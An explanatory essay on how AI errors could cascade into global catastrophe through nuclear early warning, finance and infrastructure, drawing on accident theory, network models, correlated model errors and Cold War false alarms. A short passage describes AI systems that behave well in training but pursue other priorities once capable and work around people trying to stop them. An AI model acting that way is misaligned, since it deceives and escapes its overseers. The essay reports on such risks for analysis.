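# How a Local AI Failure Could Escalate into a Global Catastrophe

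## What would it mean for a local AI failure to become a global catastrophe?

A local AI failure is an error, malfunction or unauthorised action of an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose direct harm stays within one organisation, market, region or military unit. Such failures are common. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public register, holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Examples of local harm include car crashes, leaks of personal data and biased hiring decisions. No AI failure has yet caused a global disaster. Whether a local failure could do so depends mostly on where it occurs and how other systems respond to it.

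A hypothetical case illustrates the stages. A military command uses an AI program to read satellite images, and the program mistakes a rival country's routine exercise for preparations to launch missiles. That error is the trigger. Software forwards the alert to several headquarters, which raise the readiness of their forces, and the rival notices and does the same. This is transmission, in which the mistake spreads through the actions of two armed states. Barriers, meaning anything that can stop one failure from causing the next, should prevent further escalation. One barrier is a second analysis program, but its supplier built it on the same model as the first, so it repeats the mistake. Another is the duty officer, who doubts the report but has only four minutes and no independent source to check it against. The barriers fail and one side fires. Large-scale harm follows as cities burn,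 and then countries that had no part in the dispute suffer lost harvests and disrupted trade. The last stage is recovery, which may not happen.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, similarly distinguishes between an initiating failure, its propagation, the failure of protective barriers and the loss of any ability to recover. It adds that evidence for one step does not count as evidence for the others. It is easy to show that image classifiers make mistakes, but this does not prove any later step of the invented case. The whole chain can also be no more likely than its least likely step.

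### How large is a global catastrophe?

Most discussions start from the definition in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Under this definition, a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, is a global catastrophe, even if some region escapes unscathed. One that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, is not. Bostrom and Cirkovic saw no need for a precise cut-off between these points. They count many past events as global catastrophes, including the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the 1918 influenza and both world wars.

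Later writers have mostly set higher thresholds. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) take a global catastrophe to be the loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or an event that alters humanity's future course, where recovery remains possible. They admit that the 10 per cent figure is arbitrary, and they report a rival proposal of 25 per cent together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. COVID-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, or around 0.1 per cent of humanity. That is close to or above Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper marker, but only about a hundredth of the 10 per cent threshold. Critics of the 10 per cent threshold object that it sets no period over which to count the deaths and ignores wider damage to societies and ecosystems.

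Grey and Segerie also use 10 per cent, but they count people affected, whereas Stauffer and colleagues count people lost. Counting people affected includes the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people and made far more ill.

Lawmakers define catastrophe differently. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" from an advanced AI model as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. Bostrom and Cirkovic would consider an earthquake too small to count even if it killed two hundred times as many people as this statute requires. Federal law gives no numbers. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* refers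 to events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and its list of threats includes accidental ones from emerging technologies.

From here on, *global catastrophe* means harm on the scale of millions of deaths or trillions of dollars in damage across several continents, whether or not humanity later recovers. This falls in the upper part of the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic left vague. A 10 per cent threshold would exclude nearly everything a market crash or a power failure could do, while California's would include one bad factory explosion. Deaths and dollars measure very different things, though, and a chain of failures may cause trillions of dollars in damage without killing anywhere near millions of people.

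A global catastrophe need not cause human extinction. Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks, those that threaten to end intelligent life from Earth or to reduce its quality permanently and drastically. The federal definition is narrower and covers only human extinction. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), who assessed these risks at the research organisation RAND to meet a requirement from Congress, also distinguish catastrophe from extinction. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would leave billions alive, and an argument that the survivors would also die needs separate evidence about food, climate and recovery.

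### A chain of failures or a single powerful system

Much writing on AI catastrophe instead describes one highly capable system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Grey and Segerie give two versions. In one, a system seems well behaved in training but shows other priorities once it is capable enough. In the other, a system improves itself faster than people can understand or control it. In both, the destructive power comes from the AI's own ability to plan, gather resources and work around whoever tries to stop it. Deterrence offers little protection, because a threat works only on an opponent that expects to suffer from it, and such a system might value nothing that its opponents could harm.

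The chain requires much less of the AI. The program in the invented case has no plan and no aim beyond sorting pictures, and an older, cruder program could make the same mistake. A weak trigger can be enough because other systems are already dangerous or fragile: warheads that states built long ago, banks that run on borrowed money, and hospitals that cannot work for long without electricity. Grey and Segerie classify cascading failures across connected infrastructure as systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

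Stauffer and colleagues reached a compatible view from disaster research. They used a literature review, 254 survey responses from specialists and two expert consultations to assess which of the 302 hazards on a United Nations list could escalate to a global scale. They selected ten, including nuclear agents, infrastructure disruption, faults in internet-connected devices and international armed conflict. AI was not on the original list, but they added it alongside climate change as a process that can create or amplify other hazards. They note that global effects may arrive well before any superhuman AI. These findings are expert judgements about events that have mostly not happened, so they rank concerns rather than measure risk. None of the ten hazards is financial, although Bostrom and Cirkovic name economic collapse as a candidate for global catastrophe.

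In a chain of failures, the danger a system poses depends less on its raw capability than on what it connects to and how quickly others act on its output. A better model may even make the initial error rarer. Nobody can deter a faulty classifier, but the governments, traders and engineers who pass its error along respond to threats and phone calls and can reconsider, so the chain can be broken at many points. This scenario can overlap with that of a capable system acting outside its instructions, since such a system could also set off a chain that neither it nor anyone else planned.

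### Normal accidents

The best-known explanation of why small errors grow comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia article on the theory, starts from the premise that every part of a human-built system can fail, including its design, operators and safety devices. Whether small failures combine into a large accident depends on two properties of the system.

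Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow as they happen. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has this property. An assembly line mostly lacks it, because a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Tight coupling means that parts are linked so directly and quickly that there is little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading. Steps must follow in a fixed order without delay, and the only substitutes are those that the designers built in. A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can teach an absent professor's class. Perrow is concerned with systems that have both properties.

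Three Mile Island had both. Four things went wrong. Three had happened before, and the fourth was a fault in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. Following their training, the operators cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made matters worse. More than half of the core melted. About two hours into the accident, someone new arrived and recognized what was happening. Perrow writes that without that insight, the whole core could have melted and broken through the containment.

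He calls such accidents normal, however rare they are, because they arise from the system's structure. Trying harder does not eliminate them, and extra safety devices add parts that can interact. Organising the response is also difficult, because tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, and few organisations manage both. An AI controller would provide the speed, but it might well make improvising harder, since operators would have to understand the controller as well as the plant.

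Perrow applies the theory to weapon systems, banking and finance, and his chart of industries includes military early warning and power grids. An AI failure might plausibly cascade in any of these settings.

### The high-reliability reply

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked at the same kinds of technology and asked why some organisations had so few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts accept that accidents in such systems seem normal in both theory and experience. But they point to a small number of organisations that must not fail and almost never do: a Californian electricity utility, the air traffic control system and the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers. The carriers are the hardest case to dismiss. Rochlin and colleagues observe that the Navy performs very well even though its crews are young and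 largely inexperienced and half of the officers leave each year.

The researchers credited habits such as constant attention to small failures, reluctance to accept simple explanations and deference to whoever knows most about a problem, regardless of rank. The Navy's losses fell from 776 aircraft in 1954 to seven in 2015, according to its own figures in Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. These raw totals for naval aircraft don't account for how many the Navy flew or how often, so they don't show how much the habits contributed to the decline.

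In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both normal accident and high reliability theorists for being careless about the properties they debate. Perrow classes nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet none had detonated by accident in more than sixty years. He puts manufacturing in the safest part of his chart, yet oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. He concedes he may have inferred how tightly coupled some systems are from how often they fail, which would make his argument partly circular.

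They are almost as critical of the high-reliability side. Air traffic control is safe largely because engineers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors, limited handovers and enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. The aircraft carriers that the Berkeley group studied were operating in peacetime and could delay or divert their planes. These organisations may therefore have avoided Perrow's problem because they didn't operate under the conditions that cause it.

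This criticism seems right. Engineers choose how tightly coupled each system is, usually trading some safety for efficiency, and they can also loosen the coupling. The question for AI is therefore whether a new deployment removes slack, for instance by acting in seconds where a clerk once took an hour. Duplicate safeguards offer less protection than they appear to, because they can share a flaw. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, managers took comfort from a backup seal, but the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and two warning programs built on the same AI model would be vulnerable to it.

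Perrow's later remarks also limit the reach of his theory. The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, and he blames it on large, avoidable mistakes rather than a strange interaction of small ones. By a US government count he cites, American plants had 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential over twenty years. None became another Bhopal, because the other conditions, such as wind direction and a crowd of unwarned people nearby, never occurred together. At 10,000 deaths, Bhopal would still be only as large as the disasters that Bostrom and Cirkovic exclude as too small to be global catastrophes. Even the worst failure at a single plant can hardly cause a global catastrophe unless something spreads the damage much further.

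Local failures seemed likely to spread worldwide on one occasion, the change from 1999 to 2000, but they did not. Many computers stored years as two digits, and people feared that systems everywhere would fail together. Cash machines, card networks and many power plants did have faults, but the faults stayed separate. Perrow gives much of the credit to repairs made beforehand and to widespread vigilance. He also concludes that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that his theory fits single hard-wired systems better than the loose connections between them.

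### Three chains

An AI failure would have to cross that web, and three routes look capable of carrying it.

In the nuclear chain, a false alarm from an AI component, or an intrusion that a government blames on the wrong actor, convinces one nuclear-armed state that another is attacking. Its leaders may have only minutes to decide how to respond, and if they launch, the deaths come from weapons that already exist.

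In the financial scenario, a faulty trading program sells into a falling market and sets off other programs that react to the price. The failure becomes a global catastrophe only if the losses spread to banks and other lenders, and through them damage jobs and trade in many countries.

In the infrastructure chain, an AI fault disables a service that many others depend on, such as electricity or cloud computing (the processing and storage that firms rent in large data centres). The longer the outage lasts, the more harm it does, as telephone networks, water pumps and hospitals use up their reserves before engineers can restore service.

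## Why do some failures spread while most stop?

These chains can reach a global scale only if failures keep causing further failures, and most don't. The simplest model of why some failures spread and others stop is a branching process. Each failure causes a random number of others, and the cascade ends when a whole generation of failures causes none. Let R be the average number of further failures that each one causes.

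### A threshold at one

If R is below 1, each generation of failures tends to be smaller than the last. One trigger leads on average to R failures in the next generation and R² in the one after that, so the average total, including the trigger, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). If R is above 1, a cascade may never die out. The table assumes that the number of failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, which suits events with many small, roughly independent chances of happening.

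| R | Triggers that cause no further failure | Average total failures per trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 100 |
| 1.2 | 30% | No finite average: about 31% of triggers grow without limit |

Growth "without limit" happens only on paper, since a real cascade stops when it runs out of things to break.

A small increase in coupling matters most when R is close to 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the average total from 2 failures to 2.2, while raising it from 0.94 to 0.99 increases the total from 17 to 100. Yet the share of triggers that cause no further failures hardly changes between R = 0.9 and R = 0.99. A long record of faults that did not spread is therefore weak evidence that R is well below 1.

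Power grids provide unusually good data because utilities log the lines that trip. In *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) analysed 14 years of records from one North American utility. They grouped 10,942 automatic outages into 6,687 cascades, starting a new cascade whenever an hour or more passed without an outage. Of these cascades, 84 per cent stopped after the first generation of outages.

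Estimates of R depend on which failures one counts. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, ran 50,000 simulated cascades on a standard test grid. Counting only tripped lines, they estimated R at 0.45. When they also counted substations disconnected from the grid and power cut to customers, the estimate rose to 0.64. They conclude that tracking only one type of failure makes a system look safer than it is.

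That conclusion is less certain than it looks from the numbers. In the simulation, tripped lines often led to power cuts for customers, but those cuts almost never tripped another line. Such damage makes the outcome worse without helping the cascade continue. When Qi and colleagues estimated each influence separately, the combined R implied by their results was only about 0.45. They attribute the gap to the Poisson assumption and trust the higher figure.

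### Two networks that depend on each other

Cascades are more dangerous when the damage feeds back. The best-known model of this is in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani et al., 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). The model has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station depends on one computer, which depends on that same station for electricity. A node (a station or a computer) works only while its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

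If some power stations fail at random, the computers paired with them stop, which cuts other computers off from the main group. Those computers stop too, along with the stations they control, and this cuts off more stations. The power and computer networks are wired differently, so each round of failures can disconnect stations or computers that survived the last one.

Two networks that depend on each other collapse after far fewer failures than a single network does. In a single random network whose nodes have four links on average, a large connected group shrinks smoothly towards zero and disappears when about 75 per cent of the nodes are gone. A fully interdependent pair of such networks collapses after random failures remove about 39 per cent. Just before the collapse, 31 per cent of the nodes still work, and just afterwards almost none do. In general, if nodes have k links on average,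 a large connected group lasts only if more than a fraction 1/k of the nodes survive the initial failures in a single network, or 2.4554/k in a pair. A review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), also titled *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, describes simulations of 128,000-node networks just past the collapse threshold. The working part shrank slowly over many rounds and then suddenly vanished.

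Interdependence also reverses the effect of hubs, the few nodes with very many links. In a single network, hubs protect against random failures because most failures hit minor nodes. When two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that such pairs were more fragile when links were distributed more unequally among nodes.

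However, losing 39 per cent of all nodes is hardly a local failure. The model shows that one more fault may bring down a pair of networks that has already lost many nodes, and that counting the nodes still working would give little warning. It doesn't show that one fault can bring down a healthy pair.

### Do real networks behave like this?

Real systems rarely depend on each other completely, since some servers, for example, have emergency generators. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) made only a fraction of each network depend on the other. When that fraction was below a critical value, failures still passed back and forth, but the networks declined gradually. In *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012) give the critical value as one half for random networks with four links per node.

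Bashan and colleagues found no such safe range for spatial networks, where each node connects only to its neighbours. They modelled these as square lattices, and any dependence between two lattices made the collapse abrupt. A fully interdependent pair collapsed after losing 17 per cent of the nodes in each lattice, compared with 41 per cent for a lattice on its own. Backup power would let such a pair absorb more damage, but the collapse would still be abrupt. However, their model lets a node depend on a partner anywhere on the map. Real equipment is more likely to draw power from a nearby substation, so the result may not apply directly to real networks.

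A more basic objection to treating failures as spreading from neighbour to neighbour is that when a power line fails, its current shifts to parallel paths, and the next line to overload may be far away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared a measure based only on a grid's layout with the size of blackouts in a simulation of power flows. The measure was the share of generators that the average substation could no longer reach. Across 40 areas of the eastern US grid and one standard test case, its correlation with blackout size was 0.48 overall and 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that cut off less than a tenth of these connections still caused very large blackouts. Removing ten substations at random blacked out 20 per cent of demand on average, while removing the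 ten busiest blacked out 72 per cent.

Hines and colleagues compared two models with each other, not with recorded blackouts, but utility records are consistent with their result. Dobson and colleagues found that, in the cascades that spread, 60 per cent of the steps from one generation of failures to the next went beyond the same line or its neighbours, and half covered more than 100 miles.

When a model includes the physics of a power grid, more coupling between networks can make failures less likely to spread. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) attached a communication network to a model of the Polish grid, made 5 per cent of the nodes fail at random, and varied how many substations had a link to the control centre. More links made the grid more robust, because the control system could detect overloaded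 lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines failed. This remained true when communication equipment sometimes lost power along with the area around it. More links did harm only if losing a communication node immediately cut off the generators and customers at that point, a design that Korkali and colleagues consider unrealistic.

Too many links between networks can also make a large cascade more likely. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) describes a model in which each of two networks can absorb some of the other's excess load. When the chance that a node had a link to the other network rose from 0.05 per cent to 7.5 per cent, the risk of a large cascade fell by 70 per cent. Beyond an optimal point, extra links raised the risk again because they let each network pass more load to the other.

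Coupling can therefore make a system safer or more fragile. For example, an AI controller could make a grid safer if the equipment keeps running when the controller fails, but more fragile if the equipment stops too.

### Many users of one model

A common-cause failure, such as a flaw in an AI model that thousands of organisations use, gives a cascade many starting points at once, even if those organisations have no contact with each other. At R = 1.2, one trigger has a 31 per cent chance of starting a cascade that grows without limit. With ten simultaneous triggers whose cascades spread independently, the chance that at least one grows without limit is 98 per cent. A shared model may also raise R, because a recipient that uses the same model is less likely to notice the model's mistakes.

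Using models from different suppliers would help if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did highly accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

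The random baseline is rather low, though, because some wrong answers are tempting, and people would probably choose them too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for how strongly each question draws other models to the same wrong answer. The study tested 38 models, or 703 pairs, on ten sets of questions.

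They also asked whether models that write differently share fewer failures. To measure how similar the models' writing was, they compressed the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. Two texts share patterns if they take up much less space when compressed together than separately. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance, the pairs of models with the most similar writing scored 0.167, and the pairs with the least similar writing scored 0.086. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes.

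A buyer could in principle use such a test to choose a second model as a check on the first, but the evidence for doing so is still modest. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer failures, with a correlation of −0.22. The correlation was negative on all ten sets of questions but clearly distinguishable from zero on only four. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

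*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much stronger correlation in forecasting. It tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, made by three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of those outcomes may have been in the models' training data. The paper also measures error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even independent experts would show correlated errors. Without a human comparison, it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from the models' similarity.

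Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones. They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings were random and independent. Some of these applicants were presumably poor matches whom any competent recruiter would reject, so the gap overstates the effect of shared mistakes. Still, applying to another firm protects an applicant from a bad decision less than it would if the firms' errors were independent.

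### Errors passed between AI agents

Errors can also spread between AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools with little human direction. When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how such a group can come to accept a single false claim. One agent makes the claim, others reuse it as background for their own work, and several agents then appear to believe it. The group has reached a "false consensus" once acceptance of the claim passes a set level and stays there for several rounds. An agent may also cite a log or document that doesn't support the claim, which makes the error harder to spot.

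How agents are connected affects how far a claim spreads. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out that dense connections speed up the exchange of good information but also give false claims more routes, and that highly connected agents pass on both. Agents may also store an unverified claim in memory and later retrieve it as fact, according to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), so a mistake can outlast the task in which it arose.

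But agents can also correct one another. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 experiments in ten fields of knowledge, passing answers along chains of agents that ran on three different models. They scored each answer for hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In chains of three agents, the average score fell by just over a third, from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. However, each handover also slightly reduced factual consistency and overall quality.

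In these experiments, each agent refined the answer it received, so every handover was a chance to remove errors. An agent that acts on what it receives without refining it, for instance by placing an order or changing a setting, provides no such check. A chain of three agents also has no loops or hubs, the features that the theoretical work identifies as dangerous. The experiments show that errors need not grow as they pass between agents, but they don't show what happens in larger, more interconnected groups.

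### Faster than people can react

R measures how many further failures each failure causes, but not how much time people have to step in. Dobson and colleagues note that automatic protection on a power grid finishes operating within a minute, while operators usually take up to an hour.

Suppose that R is 1.2 and that people need an hour to stop a cascade. If each generation takes 20 minutes, they intervene at the third generation, which averages fewer than two failures. If each generation takes one minute, they intervene at the sixtieth, which averages about 56,000 failures, assuming the system has that many parts. Replacing a person with a faster AI system can therefore make a cascade much larger even if the system makes no more mistakes. The replacement may also raise R if the person used to catch some errors.

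Fast reactions can also stop cascades. In simulations by Korkali and colleagues, the control system prevented blackouts by responding to overloads before the lines failed, which human operators might have been too slow to do. An AI controller fast enough to contain an overload before anyone noticed it could also misread a sensor and spread the fault just as quickly.

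## Could an AI error in missile warning start a nuclear war?

A false missile warning could start a nuclear war if a country's leaders believed it and launched their own missiles before anyone found the mistake. No false warning has gone that far, but one reached a president and others made bomber crews run to their aircraft. Ordinary computers, sensors and people caused these alarms without any AI, but the incidents show which checks an AI error would have to get past to start a war.

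### From sensor to president

An early-warning system is the network of satellites, radars and computers that detects a missile attack and reports it to commanders. After the American system produced false alarms in June 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained how it works in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites give the first sign of a launch by detecting the heat of a burning rocket motor and comparing it with the heat signatures of earlier launches. Minutes later, ground radars pick up the missile itself. The two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects, so something that fools the satellites should not also fool the radars.

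The data then go to command posts. In 1980 there were four: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado; Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and a backup in Maryland. All four received data directly from the satellites and from a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and sent the results to the other three.

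Even an ambiguous sign of a threat led to a conference call between the posts. If a threat still seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to protect US forces. A "missile attack conference" would bring in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, the posts held 3,703 routine calls and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four events reached the threat assessment stage, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

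A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, satellites would have given 25 to 30 minutes of warning, and the radars that watched for these missiles about 15 minutes. Waiting for radar confirmation would therefore have used up about half of the flight time. In the time left, officers had to assess the data and reach the president, and any order had to reach the missile crews. Robert Gates, a former White House official, later wrote that the president would have had three to seven minutes to decide.

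Missiles from submarines near the coast left even less time. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, took the call at four in the morning. He wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). All these figures date from the Cold War, but ballistic missiles are no slower today.

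The short flight times make launch on warning appealing, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. An enemy knows where land-based missile silos are, so a country that waits may lose both its missiles and the means to command them. But nobody can recall a missile after launch. If a country fires ten minutes after a false warning, it cannot undo the mistake, even though the absence of incoming warheads would have revealed the error within half an hour.

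Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, thought US war plans weakened an important safeguard in the late 1970s, when they added an option to launch under attack. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, the older practice required confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. In Perrow's terms, launch on warning tightly couples the warning system to the weapons.

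### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow entered the live warning display. Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, attribute the alarm to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls that story a distortion, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

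*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House memos, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the incident to President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but within a minute officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting no attack. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes.

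Accounts differ on how US nuclear forces responded to the alarm. Brown wrote that none went on higher alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft, and Kimball (2019) writes that both the missile and bomber forces went on full alert. Brown had better information than most, but he was defending a system he was responsible for.

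According to Gates, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980.

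A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of those zeros with twos. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later.

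The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD's staff saw no missiles, but they could not see what their own equipment was sending. The alarm escalated to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and different posts saw different numbers. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD recreated the conditions to find the fault. The alarm recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

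In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when his screen falsely reported an American missile, and the count later rose to five. According to Ross (2021), in *This Day in History*, Soviet satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for a launch. The false alarm came at a time of high political tension over American plans to deploy new missiles in Europe, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*.

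Petrov judged the alarm false, which kept it from reaching the Soviet leadership as a warning of attack. He apparently reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the radar would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first.

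On 25 January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket launched near Norway. It was a research rocket, but Russian officers could not immediately rule out a missile attack. This alarm went furthest of the four. In Frontline's interview *Alexander Pikayev*, the Russian nuclear expert says that President Boris Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket's path eventually showed that it was harmless. SurvivalBlog's *Notes for Monday January 25 2016* (2016), which is not an authoritative source, says that commanders knew after five minutes that the rocket would land outside Russia, and judged three minutes later that it was probably not part of a surprise attack.

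### How far should an officer trust an alarm?

How much trust an alarm deserves depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the occasions when there is no attack. Suppose also that, in calm times, an attack is under way on 1 occasion in 10,000. Over a million such occasions, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real.

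If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, a million occasions would include 10,000 attacks and produce 9,900 real alarms and 990 false ones, so 91 per cent of alarms would be real. In general, if p is the chance of an attack before the alarm, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

A second, equally accurate sensor with independent errors would miss only 1 per cent of real attacks, so if it detects nothing, that is strong evidence that no attack is under way.

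| Evidence | Chance of attack in calm times | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% | 91% |
| One alarm, but an independent second sensor is silent | 0.1% | 9% |
| Alarms from two independent sensors | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Two alarms, but the second sensor always copies the first | 9% | 91% |

The same silence that effectively rules out an attack in calm times still leaves a 9 per cent chance of one in a crisis. Few leaders would ignore a risk that high when missiles could be minutes away.

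Two sensors that depend on the same AI software provide much less protection than two independent ones. Suppose a flaw in the software makes the second sensor repeat one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms. False alarms from both sensors at once then become a hundred times as common as with independent sensors. In calm times, the chance of a real attack when both sensors raise an alarm falls to 50 per cent, but an officer who doesn't know about the flaw will still think it is 99 per cent. If the software always gives the same result for both sensors, the second adds no information.

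Nobody knows the chance of an attack at a given moment, and false alarms are probably more common in a crisis, when both sides move forces and test equipment. If the crisis also made false alarms ten times as frequent, the 91 per cent would fall to 50 per cent. An officer would have to estimate both effects within minutes.

### What AI could improve

AI could reduce the number of false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also suggests that AI could compare the heat from a suspected launch with known missile signatures, or recognise readings that point to a faulty sensor. American satellites already compared heat signatures in 1980, so AI would mostly improve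 an existing check.

These tools would have helped more with some of the four alarms than with others. A good image classifier might have recognised sunlight on clouds in 1983. A program that compared NORAD's display with the raw sensor data would have found the contradictions between them in 1979 and 1980 almost at once, but that comparison would hardly need AI. After June 1980, NORAD added software to check that its messages matched the data that went into them, and it removed the missile counts from its test messages.

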